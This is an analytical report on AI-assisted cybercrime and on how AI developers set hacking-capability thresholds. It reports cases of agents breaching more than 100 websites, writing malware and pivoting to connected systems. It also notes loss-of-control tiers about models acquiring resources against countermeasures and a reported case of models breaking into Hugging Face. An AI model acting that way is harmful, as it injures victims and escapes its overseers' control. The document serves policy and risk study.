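AI agents are cheap, so cover may matter more to attackers than the money they save. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker whose agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites in about three weeks and succeeded at more than 100, or roughly one in twelve. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge who watched the campaign, estimated that it used about $5,000 worth of AI services, or $50 per breached website. At that rate, the $1,000 budget of an OC1 operation, the lowest of RAND's five tiers, would pay for about 20 breaches.

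A breach of a company's website can be much less serious than a breach of the company itself. The home appliance maker SharkNinja said the hacker reached only a separate site with product support information. The tractor maker Deere had no indication that the hacker saw anything sensitive. Reuters, whose story Claims Journal carried, could not establish how much data the agents took.

### What the person and the agent each supplied

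In all four operations in the table, the agent did most of the recorded technical work, but a person decided to attack and chose the purpose.

| Operation | From the person | From the agent | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder studied by OALABS, 2026 | Targets, vague instructions and the wish to profit | Research, attack software, data collection and estimates of value | Breaches at 14 or more companies; no recorded income |
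| Data extortion, 2025 | Preferred methods and priorities among victims | Choice of data, ransom amounts and wording of threats | At least 17 organisations potentially affected; no reported payments |
| ShinyHunters affiliate, 2026 | Broad goals | Nearly all the work of the theft | Data from about 200 customers of one provider |
| Website campaign, 2026 | A type of target and preferred tactics, in under 100 Chinese characters | Hours of probing and the break-ins | More than 100 websites breached; amount of stolen data unknown |

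Anthropic found that people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, making money from the results and reviewing what the agents had done. In several of the most serious breaches, a person directed every step of the operation. Anthropic also judged that agents reduce the cost of an attack but leave the possible payoff largely unchanged. This fits the older cases, in which the payoff often depended on victims and other companies.

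The number of actions a user and an AI agent each take is a poor measure of what each contributes. Cisco's security research group, Talos, found an agent that had performed more than 4,200 actions for a Chinese-speaking user in two long sessions, while the user supplied goals, logins and an occasional hint. Most of those actions needed no decision from the user, but a single hint can save an agent hours. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described another campaign in which an agent looked for targets and launched attacks by itself, but the confirmed damage came from the hacker's manual work.

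The case Fagerland described comes closest to an agent working alone. He said the agents completed the intrusions without human intervention, and each one typically took about 23 hours. The hacker still chose shopping websites, set up the agents and would have had to find a use for whatever they took. An independent agent could probably choose its own targets when any vulnerable website will do. There is much less evidence about whether it could make money from what it took. Another hacker Fagerland observed tried to have agents rob a cryptocurrency exchange, but the published account doesn't report a successful theft.

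### Skill and ability

In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, July 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier distinguishes skill, which is what a person knows how to do, from ability, which is what they can get done with the tools available. For most of history the two went together, but computers have separated them. Schneier cites the precedent of the "script kiddie", a mocking name for someone who attacks computers with programs that other people wrote. Once those programs were widely available, more people could carry out attacks. AI agents widen the gap further because they can adapt to a target, whereas an old attack program did the same thing every time.

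Schneier thinks skill used to provide some protection. Doctors know how to poison people, but very few do, and he attributes this to the moral code they absorb during years of training. People who get the ability without the training don't absorb the code.

That argument works less well for young hackers, who often learned in places where they were more likely to meet other offenders than to learn a professional code of conduct. But learning in a group exposed them to rivals, which a person who learns alone with an agent may avoid.

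Another objection, from a reader who commented on the essay, is that if a company's defences can stop one script kiddie, they can stop all of them, so it does not matter how many there are. This is reasonable if the attacks and tools are identical, but weaker for agents, which can try different approaches for a day at a time, long after a script kiddie would have got bored and given up.

### How much the person's skill still matters

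Cisco Talos published the strongest evidence that skill still matters when people use AI agents. In August 2026 it reported on a large collection of logs and files that AI users had left exposed. It concluded that a person's existing skill largely determined how much AI helped. Beginners could produce working malware but struggled to improve or repair it. Skilled users built far more effective systems, and some searched steadily for zero-days.

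One user who seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked televisions got an AI model to write software for flooding attacks. The user showed little understanding of how it worked and struggled when it needed changes. Another user repeatedly demanded that a model find serious flaws but couldn't suggest where to look. By contrast, someone who appeared to be a legitimate security researcher gave a model precise rules and produced more than 40 organised findings.

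Talos also found users who were strong in one area and weak in another. It rated the operator of a bulk email system as intermediate to advanced at running email campaigns, but novice to intermediate at programming. A French-speaking hacker with similar programming ability was better at running intrusions, and used AI to build a system that collected files from 54 targets. In both cases, AI made up for the user's weaker area. Calling these users "low-skilled" overlooks the knowledge that made the agent useful. The OALABS intruder is more worrying because the researchers saw little sign of any expertise.

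Amazon found similar limits in a larger campaign. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a person or small group with low to medium skill who got into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries in less than six weeks. AI made the attackers far more productive but not much better at difficult intrusions. They largely failed at anything beyond the simplest methods and moved on when they met good defences.

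These limits may not last. The AWS campaign ended in February 2026. By October, Fagerland was watching agents that failed to get into a large company's main application, found a less obvious system connected to it, and worked on that system for hours until they reported success. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, said a script kiddie could not easily have come up with such solutions. Either better models or a more capable hacker could explain the difference, and nobody has published an assessment of the hacker's skill that would help tell which.

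Evidence from criminal forums points to a smaller effect. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) draws on a collection of more than 100 million posts and chat messages from over 15 years and finds that AI had not significantly lowered the skill barrier. Low-skilled users got little from AI coding tools because they could already find ready-made attack programs, and newcomers valued the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge. AI had made more difference to fraud and to running large numbers of fake accounts.

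Hughes and colleagues published in March 2026, so they could not cover agents used later that year. Forum posts are also better evidence of what a community does than of what one person does alone with an agent. Their study is still a useful corrective to case reports because it looked at a whole criminal population, not just its most striking members.

### Missing comparisons

The case reports can't be used to estimate how often an amateur with an agent succeeds, because the sample is skewed. Anthropic says that its September 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it had found. The cases also cover only Anthropic's own service. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos, so the cases don't show how much those models would help an amateur.

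Most of the other evidence comes from material that people carelessly left exposed. Talos collected logs that users had exposed, AWS found the attackers' plans on a publicly accessible server, and Fagerland found control panels that hackers had left open. The reporter Raphael Satter described how another security company, Gambit, read 28 chat sessions because a ransomware gang had exposed its server. Careful attackers, who are probably more skilled on average, are largely missing from this evidence, so it may overstate the share of AI-assisted attackers who are beginners and understate what an expert with an agent can do.

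Security firms also sell protection against the attacks they describe, and AI developers want to show that they catch misuse. The website campaign is unusually well corroborated because Reuters identified victims from the hacker's own records and several of them confirmed an incident. This evidence confirms the break-ins but not how much the agents contributed to them.

None of the case reports has a control group, so they cannot show what each attacker would have done without AI. Some might have given up, while others might have used ready-made programs and attacked fewer targets. AI may therefore have made almost the whole operation possible, or only made it faster. Anthropic's statement that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier is an expert judgement, not a measurement.

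RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, the trial that found no significant uplift from chatbots, gave AI tools to a random half of its 157 participants and used the other half as a control group. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the two halves differed much in skill at the start. The case reports cannot rule out such a difference between amateurs who used AI and those who did not. But the trial's participants were doing exercises, not attacking real victims, so it could not test whether AI helps with choosing a victim, dealing with defenders or getting paid.

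A hacking competition provided a larger but weaker comparison. The training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that experienced teams gained a lot from the agents, while less skilled teams did worse with them. The teams seem to have chosen whether to use AI, so they may have differed in other ways. The result agrees with what Talos found but seems at odds with the OALABS case. However, a beginner may do badly in a competition with set problems and a time limit, yet succeed against real companies by trying many until they find a vulnerable one.

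### A baseline that moves

The main cases involving Mirai, the Twitter takeover, Parks and Lapsus$ all predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they show what people could do without modern AI. Later cases are harder to interpret because prosecutors have no particular reason to mention that a defendant used an agent. If a court file doesn't mention AI, that does not show that the person worked without it.

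A developer that compares a new model with what amateurs achieved in 2026 may be comparing it with people who were already using AI. The model could then appear to fall short of "human" performance that an older model partly produced. To find out whether an agent can match an amateur, the developer needs the older cases in which amateurs worked without AI, even though those cases involved weaker defences.

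The marginal risk of a new model should be measured against what amateurs can do with today's agents, because attackers can already use those. But repeating this comparison at every release can hide a gradual increase in risk. Suppose each new model let an amateur breach a quarter more websites than the last. No single release would look alarming, but after five releases the number would have roughly tripled. A developer would notice this only if it also kept comparing amateurs who use its models with amateurs who have no AI.

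RAND's tiers have a similar problem, since they count people, time and money but not the labour of agents. The hacker in the website campaign seems to have been one person who spent a few weeks and about $5,000, which is well within OC2. A hundred break-ins is a lot for one person in that time, but it does not prove a higher tier, because breaking into any 100 of 1,200 websites is much easier than breaking into one chosen company.

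The baseline could also fall. Sperisen and colleagues point out that exercises that test only attacks leave out how AI helps defenders. If companies use AI to find and fix their weaknesses, an amateur without an agent may achieve less than Lapsus$ did in 2022, and even an amateur with an agent may have to work harder for the same result.

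## What one case can and cannot prove

The older cases are better evidence of what amateurs can do without AI, but they are still evidence about people. To learn about an AI system from them, a developer has to infer what software could do from what a group did, and the court record supports only some of the steps in that inference.

### The argument, step by step

1. A small amateur group with technical skill S and other assets A (such as money, contacts or a convincing voice) achieved an outcome O.
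2. So S and A together were enough for O at least once, against the defences of the time.
3. An AI system has skill S.
4. It also has A, or substitutes that work as well.
5. Defences are no stronger now.
6. So the AI system could achieve O.

A court file can show what a group did and some of how they did it. Determining whether an AI system has the same skill and assets, and whether companies have since improved their defences, requires separate evidence. Going from "teenagers did it" to "a model as good at hacking as those teenagers could do it" assumes that the model also has the group's assets and that defences have not improved.

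Even the second step is weaker than it seems, because Lapsus$ failed against some targets with much the same members and skills. S and A alone were therefore not enough, and the group also needed a company with a weakness it could exploit at the time. A successful intrusion shows that the chance of success was above zero, but not whether it was one in two or one in two thousand.

The records of amateur intrusions consist mostly of successes, which can hide large differences in reliability. In one setting, *Bank-World* (2026), an ordinary office benchmark, gave two AI models 25 banking tasks and eight attempts at each. The Gemini model completed 19 tasks at least once and the Opus model completed 17. But Opus completed six tasks on all eight attempts, and Gemini completed none that consistently. Someone who saw only the successes would think Gemini was slightly better, even though a bank that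 needed reliable work would choose Opus.

A case also can't show that the group needed all of its skill. In October 2015, hackers stole customer details from the British internet provider TalkTalk, which described them as "very smart". Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, point out that the hackers were teenagers using a method older than they were. The regulator fined TalkTalk a record £400,000 for failing to take the most basic precautions. The breach doesn't show that the teenagers needed to be excellent programmers, though some of them may have been.

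One case puts an upper limit on the minimum skill required to cause a harm. If a group with skill level S succeeded, then an attacker with the same other assets needs no more skill than S, and may need much less. This is enough to refute a developer's claim that only experts could cause that harm. It doesn't show that a model with less skill than S couldn't cause it, because the minimum may be lower.

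### How skilled the intruders really were

All of this assumes someone can work out what S was. Collier and Clayton argue that almost everyone involved in a cybercrime has a reason to exaggerate its sophistication. Attackers want status among their peers, victims want to look blameless, and security companies want to sell products. The police may want to explain why they haven't caught anyone, or to get more credit when they have.

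Collier and Clayton describe a 17-year-old in Lincolnshire who set up a fake gift-voucher website in April 2020 and took £6,000 in a week. Police found that he had 12,000 credit card numbers and 197 PayPal accounts, which had received £323,000. The £200,000 he had put into cryptocurrency was worth more than £2 million by the time of his trial. The judge called the fraud sophisticated, but Collier and Clayton call it "pretty run-of-the-mill" because copying a website and buying adverts for it take little skill.

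In the United States, a finding of "sophisticated means" can lengthen a sentence for fraud. The share of frauds that courts classed as sophisticated rose from 2.9% in 2005 to 11.7% in 2013. Research cited by Collier and Clayton attributes the rise to a falling standard, because technology had made once-difficult methods easy.

Not every record is exaggerated, as the security companies' low opinion of Lapsus$ shows. But when a record overstates S, a capability threshold based on it will be too high.

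### Who is missing from the record

The available cases also have a selection bias, because they mostly leave out failed attacks and successful attackers who were never caught.

Minor computer offences are common among young people. In a survey publicised by the National Crime Agency, 20% of children aged 10 to 16 behaved in ways that break the main British law against hacking. VU Amsterdam reports that a narrow majority of 892 Dutch students on computing courses had recently committed some kind of cyber offence, and that the most common offences were often simple ones.

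Few of these people become serious hackers. The National Crime Agency's *Youth Pathways into Cyber Crime in the UK* (2022) found that eight of 67 young people involved in flooding attacks, or 12%, went on to more serious cyber offences. Dutch authorities have found that an early interest in hacking often fades by age 20, according to Red Hot Cyber's *Digital Crime Among Teenagers* (2025).

Lapsus$ is an extreme case drawn from a very large number of amateur groups. If a thousand such groups each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of breaching a major company, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 63%. Any group that succeeded would become famous, and hardly anyone would hear about the rest. Lapsus$ could therefore exist even if almost every amateur group had almost no chance of breaching a large company.

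Age adds to the distortion, because a teenage hacker makes a better story than a middle-aged one. ITPro's *The rise of teen hackers ‘makes for a good headline’* reports that a security company analyzed 418 publicly announced law enforcement actions and identified people in their thirties and forties as the greatest threat. The sample includes only people the police caught, but the finding is still a reason not to treat youth as a sign of unusual danger.

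The absence of uncaught offenders biases the record in the other direction. *Assessing the Factors Associated With the Detection of Juvenile Hacking Behaviors* (Lee and Holt, 2020) analysed a survey of 51,059 pupils in 30 countries. About 7.3% said they had hacked, and only a quarter of those said anyone had found out about the most recent time. Compared with pupils who didn't hack, the undetected hackers were more likely to own a computer and a phone, spent more time on screens and had less parental supervision. The detected hackers showed none of these differences from pupils who didn't hack.

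The survey is only a rough guide. It took place between 2005 and 2007, pupils decided for themselves what counted as hacking, and those who were caught may have been caught by a parent rather than the police. But it suggests that people who get caught are a poor sample of people who hack.

Police records have a similar gap. *Cyber-Offending and Traditional Offending over the Life-Course* (Weulen Kranenbarg, Ruiter and colleagues, 2018) used Dutch data on adults for 2000 to 2012 and found 870 people suspected of a cybercrime and more than 1.1 million suspected of other crimes. Yet in a 2016 national survey, malicious hacking was the crime people most often said they had suffered, at 4.9% of the population. The police data also put someone who guessed a password in the same category as a skilled intruder.

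In *Distinct group, distinct traits?*, Bekkers, Moneva and Leukfeldt (2025) surveyed Dutch people aged 16 to 25, asking about technical hacking and password guessing separately. They suggest that self-control, which normally makes crime less likely, may help people commit cybercrime. But Lee and Holt, who defined hacking more broadly, found that both detected and undetected hackers had less self-control than other pupils. The groups in the court record boasted publicly and offended while on bail, so they look more like Lee and Holt's hackers, but more disciplined groups may be harder to catch.

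The skill level of the young people who come to official attention depends partly on who identifies them. The National Crime Agency found that nearly all the people its own cyber unit had identified for preventive work were involved in low-skilled activity. Schools and local police were more likely to report skilled offenders, probably because teachers know their pupils.

One recorded success shows that a group's skill and assets were enough at least once, however many failures went unrecorded. Unrecorded successes could only show that amateurs can do more than the record suggests, or can do it with less skill. The record can't give a reliable success rate, because missing failures make the rate look too high, missing successes make it look too low, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

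### Whether technical skill was what mattered

Some criminologists doubt that an individual's technical skill explains much about cybercrime. In *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier, Clayton and colleagues describe a very small group of people who find software flaws and a somewhat larger group that turns the flaws into tools. Many more people use those tools but can't make them, and the largest group isn't technical and just buys services or runs scams.

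Much of the work that supports this economy is dull. People who rent out networks of hijacked computers have to advertise, maintain servers and answer customers' complaints. Collier and colleagues think criminology has focused too much on the exciting roles. *Getting Bored of Cyberwar* (2022), a study of two groups that defaced websites during the war in Ukraine, treats the groups' technical skill as largely irrelevant in an industrialised criminal economy, and so doesn't discuss it in detail.

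Hughes and colleagues likewise see logistics, particularly administration, dealing with customers and turning the proceeds into usable money, as a main obstacle to growth for many criminal businesses. They also say the underground rarely if ever produces new types of software flaw. Criminals don't usually need new types to succeed. In 2011 the British government said that at least 80% of successful attacks exploited weaknesses that simple good practice would have avoided.

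If these researchers are right, much of the amateur groups' effectiveness came from A rather than S, and a hacking test measures the less important of the two. Routine work may also be where an AI agent would have the biggest advantage over people, because it can keep answering complaints or checking servers without getting bored. Collier and colleagues found that boredom draws some young people into hacking but can also make them quit once hacking starts to feel like a job.

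These studies mostly cover everyday cybercrime, though. Breaking into a company such as Nvidia isn't routine, and the skilled minority may matter more in the cases that worry AI developers than in the average website defacement.

### What repeated attempts do to the odds

Even an unlikely intrusion will probably happen if somebody tries often enough. If each attempt has probability p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives this standard formula in its study of AI models that get many tries at a problem.

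If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. With 300 attempts, that chance rises to about 95%.

This only works if the attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another, and if every attempt has the same chance of success. *Bank-World* attaches the same condition to its statistics on repeated attempts. Real intrusions rarely meet it, and the table shows how much the answer can change when they don't. The table's assumptions are invented for illustration, and in every row the first attempt has an average chance of success of 1%.

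| Assumption | At least one success in 100 attempts | In 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts are independent | 63% | 95% |
| All attempts are on one company, chosen from a population in which half have a 2% chance per attempt and half are impossible to breach | 43% | 50% |
| Defenders learn, so each failure cuts the next attempt's chance by a fiftieth | 35% | 39% |
| All attempts succeed or fail together | 1% | 1% |

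In the second row, the targets differ. Repeated attempts help against a company that is difficult to breach but not against one that is impossible to breach, so the total can never exceed 50%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found a less extreme version of this in AI models' attempts at mathematical problems. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over many problems, that chance fell much more slowly, because a few problems had a tiny chance of success on each try.

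Learning by defenders has a larger effect. In the third row, the chance of success per attempt drops from 1% to 0.98% after the first failure, then to about 0.96%, and so on. The probability of ever succeeding levels off at about 39%, no matter how many attempts follow.

Defenders learn faster when they tell one another about attacks. Several cryptocurrency firms quickly blocked payments to the Twitter scammers, but the Cyber Safety Review Board found that companies chronically underreport attacks, which makes it harder for the government to warn other targets. If a company keeps quiet about an attempt, the next company is no better prepared, and the attacker's odds stay closer to those in the first row. Prompt warnings matter even more against software that can make as many attempts in a day as a teenager could in a year.

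The last row is a particular concern for AI agents. If a hundred copies of one model all make the same mistake at the same obstacle, they may all fail in the same way, and a hundred attempts are then little more likely to succeed than one. Real attempts would probably fall somewhere between this case and full independence, because the copies' outputs vary and they would face different systems.

Attackers learn too, which raises their odds. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) treats each attempt as a set of components. After a failure, a person can make a new version of a component or reuse the best earlier one. People who build on earlier attempts should have shorter runs of failure than chance alone would produce. If an attacker started with a 1% chance of success and raised it by a fiftieth of its current value after each failure, while defenders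 learned nothing, 100 attempts would give about a 96% chance of at least one success.

An agent's success rate in a test can't simply go into the formula either. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a later version did so in six of ten. But the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts, and the network had no active defenders who could learn from its failed attempts.

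### What the groups had that software lacks, and the reverse

Step 4 of the argument requires an AI system to have the group's other assets or adequate substitutes. Tests of hacking skill measure few of these assets.

| Asset | What it gave the human groups | What an AI agent has |
|---|---|---|
| Friends | Teaching, encouragement and extra people | Copies, which have the same skills immediately but also the same weaknesses |
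| A criminal market | Logins, tools and inside help for sale | The same market, if it has money and sellers will deal with it |
| A native accent | Credibility on the phone | Fluency in many languages, though something else may give it away |
| A legal identity | Bank accounts, phone contracts and customer accounts | None of its own |
| A body | The ability to handle phones and meet people | No physical presence, but nobody can imprison it |

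Friends may be the hardest to replace, because they did more than teach. The National Crime Agency judged that a sense of belonging and the respect of other hackers were likely key reasons why young people moved on to more serious offences. An agent wouldn't need that motivation if someone had given it a goal, but a friend can also point out a bad plan, which a copy of the same model is less likely to detect.

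The criminal market is the asset that has grown most. In their foreword to the Lapsus$ review, the heads of the Cyber Safety Review Board recalled *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a schoolboy hacks into a military computer. They thought little had changed in 40 years except that curious teenagers now encounter a vast criminal economy. AI models would also be able to use at least part of that economy. The National Crime Agency found that the most sophisticated hacking forums were exclusively in Russian, which kept out most British offenders. Language might be less of a barrier for AI models, since current ones read and write Russian well.

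Software has some advantages over people because it can be copied, works fast and does not tire. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested how well agents and professionals found weaknesses in a university's live network of about 8,000 computers. The agents were good at searching systematically and following several leads at once. Some versions of one agent cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. But the agents reported more nonexistent weaknesses than the professionals did, and they had trouble with graphical interfaces.

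Any teenager can use a mouse, so nobody would think to list it among the skills of Lapsus$. A description of S drawn from a court file will leave out hundreds of such abilities because the file's writers took them for granted. Newer models may no longer struggle to use a mouse, but lacking another basic ability could still stop an agent that is better than any amateur at the parts of an intrusion that people find difficult.

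### The case for using amateurs as a baseline, and the case against

The best reason to use these cases is that they really happened, at companies whose staff fought back and in countries whose police were looking for the attackers. No test of an AI agent fully reproduces those conditions. Selection bias does not undermine the central claim that a small amateur group can breach a well-defended company, because one success proves it however many other groups failed. The Lapsus$ attacks are therefore still evidence against setting the threshold for dangerous AI capability at the ability to find zero-days.

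These attacks don't support a direct prediction that a model with technical skill S will achieve outcome O. They succeeded against the defences of their day, and a model that matches a group's skill may still lack the other assets that contributed most to the group's success. These limits weaken the case for a lower threshold much less. To defend a threshold above S, a developer would need evidence that defences have improved or that its model lacks those assets.

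A deeper objection is that an AI system can have one ability without the others that usually accompany it in people. When a teenager talks a help desk into resetting a password, it's safe to assume they can also remember what happened last week and tell a joke from a threat. A model might write better attack software than any amateur and still lose track of its own plan. "A system with skill S" may therefore describe no real model, because models will be far above the amateurs in some respects and far below them in others. The criminologists' findings strengthen this objection, since they suggest that social ties and routine administration mattered at least as much as code.

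Hughes and colleagues go further, writing that scenarios in which AI systems break out and seize money and computing power "seem to be science fiction". Four months after they published, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The incident shows how quickly a judgement based on past criminals can go out of date, though it doesn't show that an AI system could support itself through crime.

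The objection about packages rules out a single score that ranks a model above or below "an amateur". A developer can still divide a case into the tasks the group had to do, including the ordinary ones, and test a model on each. If the model does well on nine tasks and fails the tenth, the developer has identified a gap. That gap may be temporary, and a human accomplice might fill it in the meantime.

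*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining such results in Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of connected factors where the probability of each factor depends on the ones that lead to it. New evidence about one factor then changes the overall estimate. The paper criticizes many existing thresholds for relying only on capability tests or narrow scenarios and for having weak links to evidence.

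Applying this to an amateur case would replace the yes-or-no steps of the argument with probabilities. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that its model has the group's technical skill, 50% sure that it has adequate substitutes for the other assets, and 80% sure that defences are no stronger. If these judgements are independent, there is a 36% chance that all three are true, which would put the model in as good a position as the group was. The developer would still need to know how often a group in that position succeeds. The cases don't provide that figure, so it would have to come from expert judgement or from tests in which the defenders fight back.

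## How AI developers describe the attacker they have in mind

A developer must decide which group of attackers it means before comparing its model with them, and many frontier safety policies don't specify one. Zhang collected every description of an attacker in the twelve policies available on April 21, 2026. For hacking, five policies (Anthropic's, Cohere's, Naver's, Nvidia's and xAI's) described no attacker. Others used labels such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" without specifying how much skill or money that meant.

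The AI company Magic gave the most specific description, a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million worth of computing. It set its limit at the point where that person would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. Because Magic specifies an education, a time and a budget, a tester could design an evaluation around that student, which would be much harder to do from a term like "well-resourced".

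### The thresholds for hacking

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own approach, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The table's wording for Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon comes from Zhang and Jackson and colleagues. Those four companies may have revised their policies since April 2026.

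| Developer and policy date | Attacker in mind | What the model must make possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | None in the thresholds; "professional hackers" elsewhere | High: automated attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or automated discovery and use of vulnerabilities. Critical: zero-day attacks on many well-protected critical systems without human help, or novel attacks from a broad instruction |
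| OpenAI's legal framework, undated | "Small organizations" in Tier 2 | Tier 2 largely matches High, and Tier 3 matches Critical |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | None in the threshold; "well-resourced state actors" elsewhere | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None | No threshold for hacking |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | High: low- to medium-skilled. Critical: low-skilled, or expert and well-resourced | High: highly disruptive or destructive attacks. Critical: exploiting major vulnerabilities, or, for experts, novel attacks on hardened targets |
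| Meta, 2025 and April 2026 | None, but a comparison with expert teams | 2025: automated break-ins to well-protected companies, large-scale scams, or finding flaws that would take experts a month. The 2026 version still uses the one-month comparison |
| Amazon, February 2025 | "Moderately skilled", with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking | Discovering valuable new vulnerabilities and automating their use |

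Anthropic used to list hacking as a possible danger without setting a threshold for it, and removed the category in February 2026. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research. Jackson and colleagues note that Anthropic has tiers for hacking in a separate compliance document, but Zhang found no description of an attacker there either.

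*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes the visible effects of this difference between the companies in April 2026. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and started a programme for trusted users. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better on the same simulated attack, but no hacking threshold applied to it. Anthropic still restricted access because of the model's hacking ability. A developer without a threshold can still be cautious, but outsiders can't predict what it will do or check whether it kept a promise.

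In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, its highest threshold, in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for a High model, and also during development for a Critical one.

The lower end of OpenAI's scale is more relevant to amateurs. Tier 1, the lowest tier in its legal framework, includes technical help with known attack methods, and one of OpenAI's examples is a coordinated campaign against several organisations. Lapsus$ ran such campaigns with mostly known methods. A model that helped a similar group but left enough of the work to people might therefore stay in Tier 1.

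*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, raises a similar concern that AI might greatly increase what people can do before it automates attacks. But the commentary considers misuse of a company's own service relatively low-stakes, because small-scale misuse would probably be noticed first and the company could then withdraw the model. Anthropic has caught many people misusing its service, though some had already stolen data from many organisations.

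OpenAI also considers that the model itself could be the attacker. Its legal framework counts autonomous conduct as loss of control if the same conduct by a person would be extortion or theft. The highest tier for loss of control includes acquiring resources and expanding capacity "against active countermeasures", which covers much of what an agent would need to support itself. But OpenAI assigns this ability to a model that outperforms the most expert humans on most complex projects. Amateurs with nowhere near that level of skill have stolen millions of dollars and resumed hacking after police seized their devices. An AI agent might likewise start gathering resources well before it reached OpenAI's highest tier. OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

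AI developers' safety policies are also vague about risks other than hacking. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve policies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The median overall score was 18%, but a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%. The scores cover only written policies, so a company's actual practice may be better or worse.

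A footnote in Anthropic's July 2026 policy explains that a "well-resourced team" might have millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programmes. The definition applies only to biological and chemical weapons, but a similarly short footnote could clarify what a developer means by a group of hackers.

### Zhang's six attributes, applied to Lapsus$

Zhang proposes that developers replace labels with a profile that rates the attacker on six attributes, each with its own scale. A developer would fill in the profile before testing a model, much as medical researchers register a plan before a trial. This would make it harder for the developer to decide, after seeing the results, that the test had been about a different attacker.

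Zhang does not profile Lapsus$, but the Cyber Safety Review Board's findings are enough to place the group on some of the scales.

| Attribute | Zhang's scale | Lapsus$ | Evidence and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Five tiers, from using a chatbot to inventing new AI methods | Unknown | The attacks came before ChatGPT, and the Board did not assess skill with AI |
| Prior knowledge | Five tiers, from none to intuitive mastery | Third or fourth | Members could plan and carry out intrusions, but it is rarely clear who did what |
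| Organisation | Five tiers, from one person or a small cluster to an institution of 100 or more | Second: about four to twelve people with informal leadership | One security company counted eight to ten known members |
| Infrastructure | Four tiers: public resources, restricted access, the group's own facilities, very large facilities | At least second | The group got into restricted systems and advertised for insiders; what it owned is unclear |
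| Finance | Five tiers, from under $1,000 to over $10 million | Unknown | It offered insiders up to $20,000 a week, but there is no proof that it paid |
| Time | Five tiers, from under a day to over six months | Fifth for the group; lower for a single intrusion | It was active for about a year and attacked quickly, but preparation times are unknown |

Lapsus$'s budget is unknown, and its size could change how a developer designs a test. Zhang's second tier for finance ends at $50,000. If Lapsus$ paid one insider the advertised maximum for three weeks, it spent $60,000 and belongs in the third tier, which goes up to $1 million. If nobody answered the advertisement, its budget may have been tiny.

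Time is also ambiguous, because it depends on how the attacker's objective is defined. Zhang measures how long an attacker pursues a harmful objective, including preparation, but Lapsus$'s objective could be stealing one company's data or gaining notoriety over a year. A developer that models a single intrusion might give its agent two days, while one that models the whole group would need a test in which the agent can fail against one target and move on to another.

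None of the six attributes specifically covers persuasion, the group's most important skill. A developer could count persuasion as part of prior knowledge, but could also complete the whole profile without recording that the group talked its way into companies.

Some of the scales also rest on evidence about very different attackers. Zhang based the organisation scale largely on a study of terrorist groups, and the finance scale largely on the costs of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe. Hackers' costs differ because hackers can pay for one intrusion with the proceeds of another. For hacking, the time scale draws on how long intruders stay in a network before anyone detects them, which was a median of 14 days in 2025. The length of stay depends on the victim as well as the intruder, and it leaves out preparation. Zhang treats these figures as rough proxies.

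A profile of the attacker is still more useful than a label. Zhang describes a five-person criminal group that is good at building tools around AI models and has between $50,000 and $1 million, but knows only the basics of hacking. Lapsus$ probably knew much more about hacking, and nobody knows how well its members could have used AI. A developer might call both groups "moderately capable", but they would need different kinds of help. Zhang's group would mainly need a model to fill gaps in its knowledge of hacking, while Lapsus$ might have gained more from a model that let it attack more companies at once.

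### Which policies would cover a group like Lapsus$

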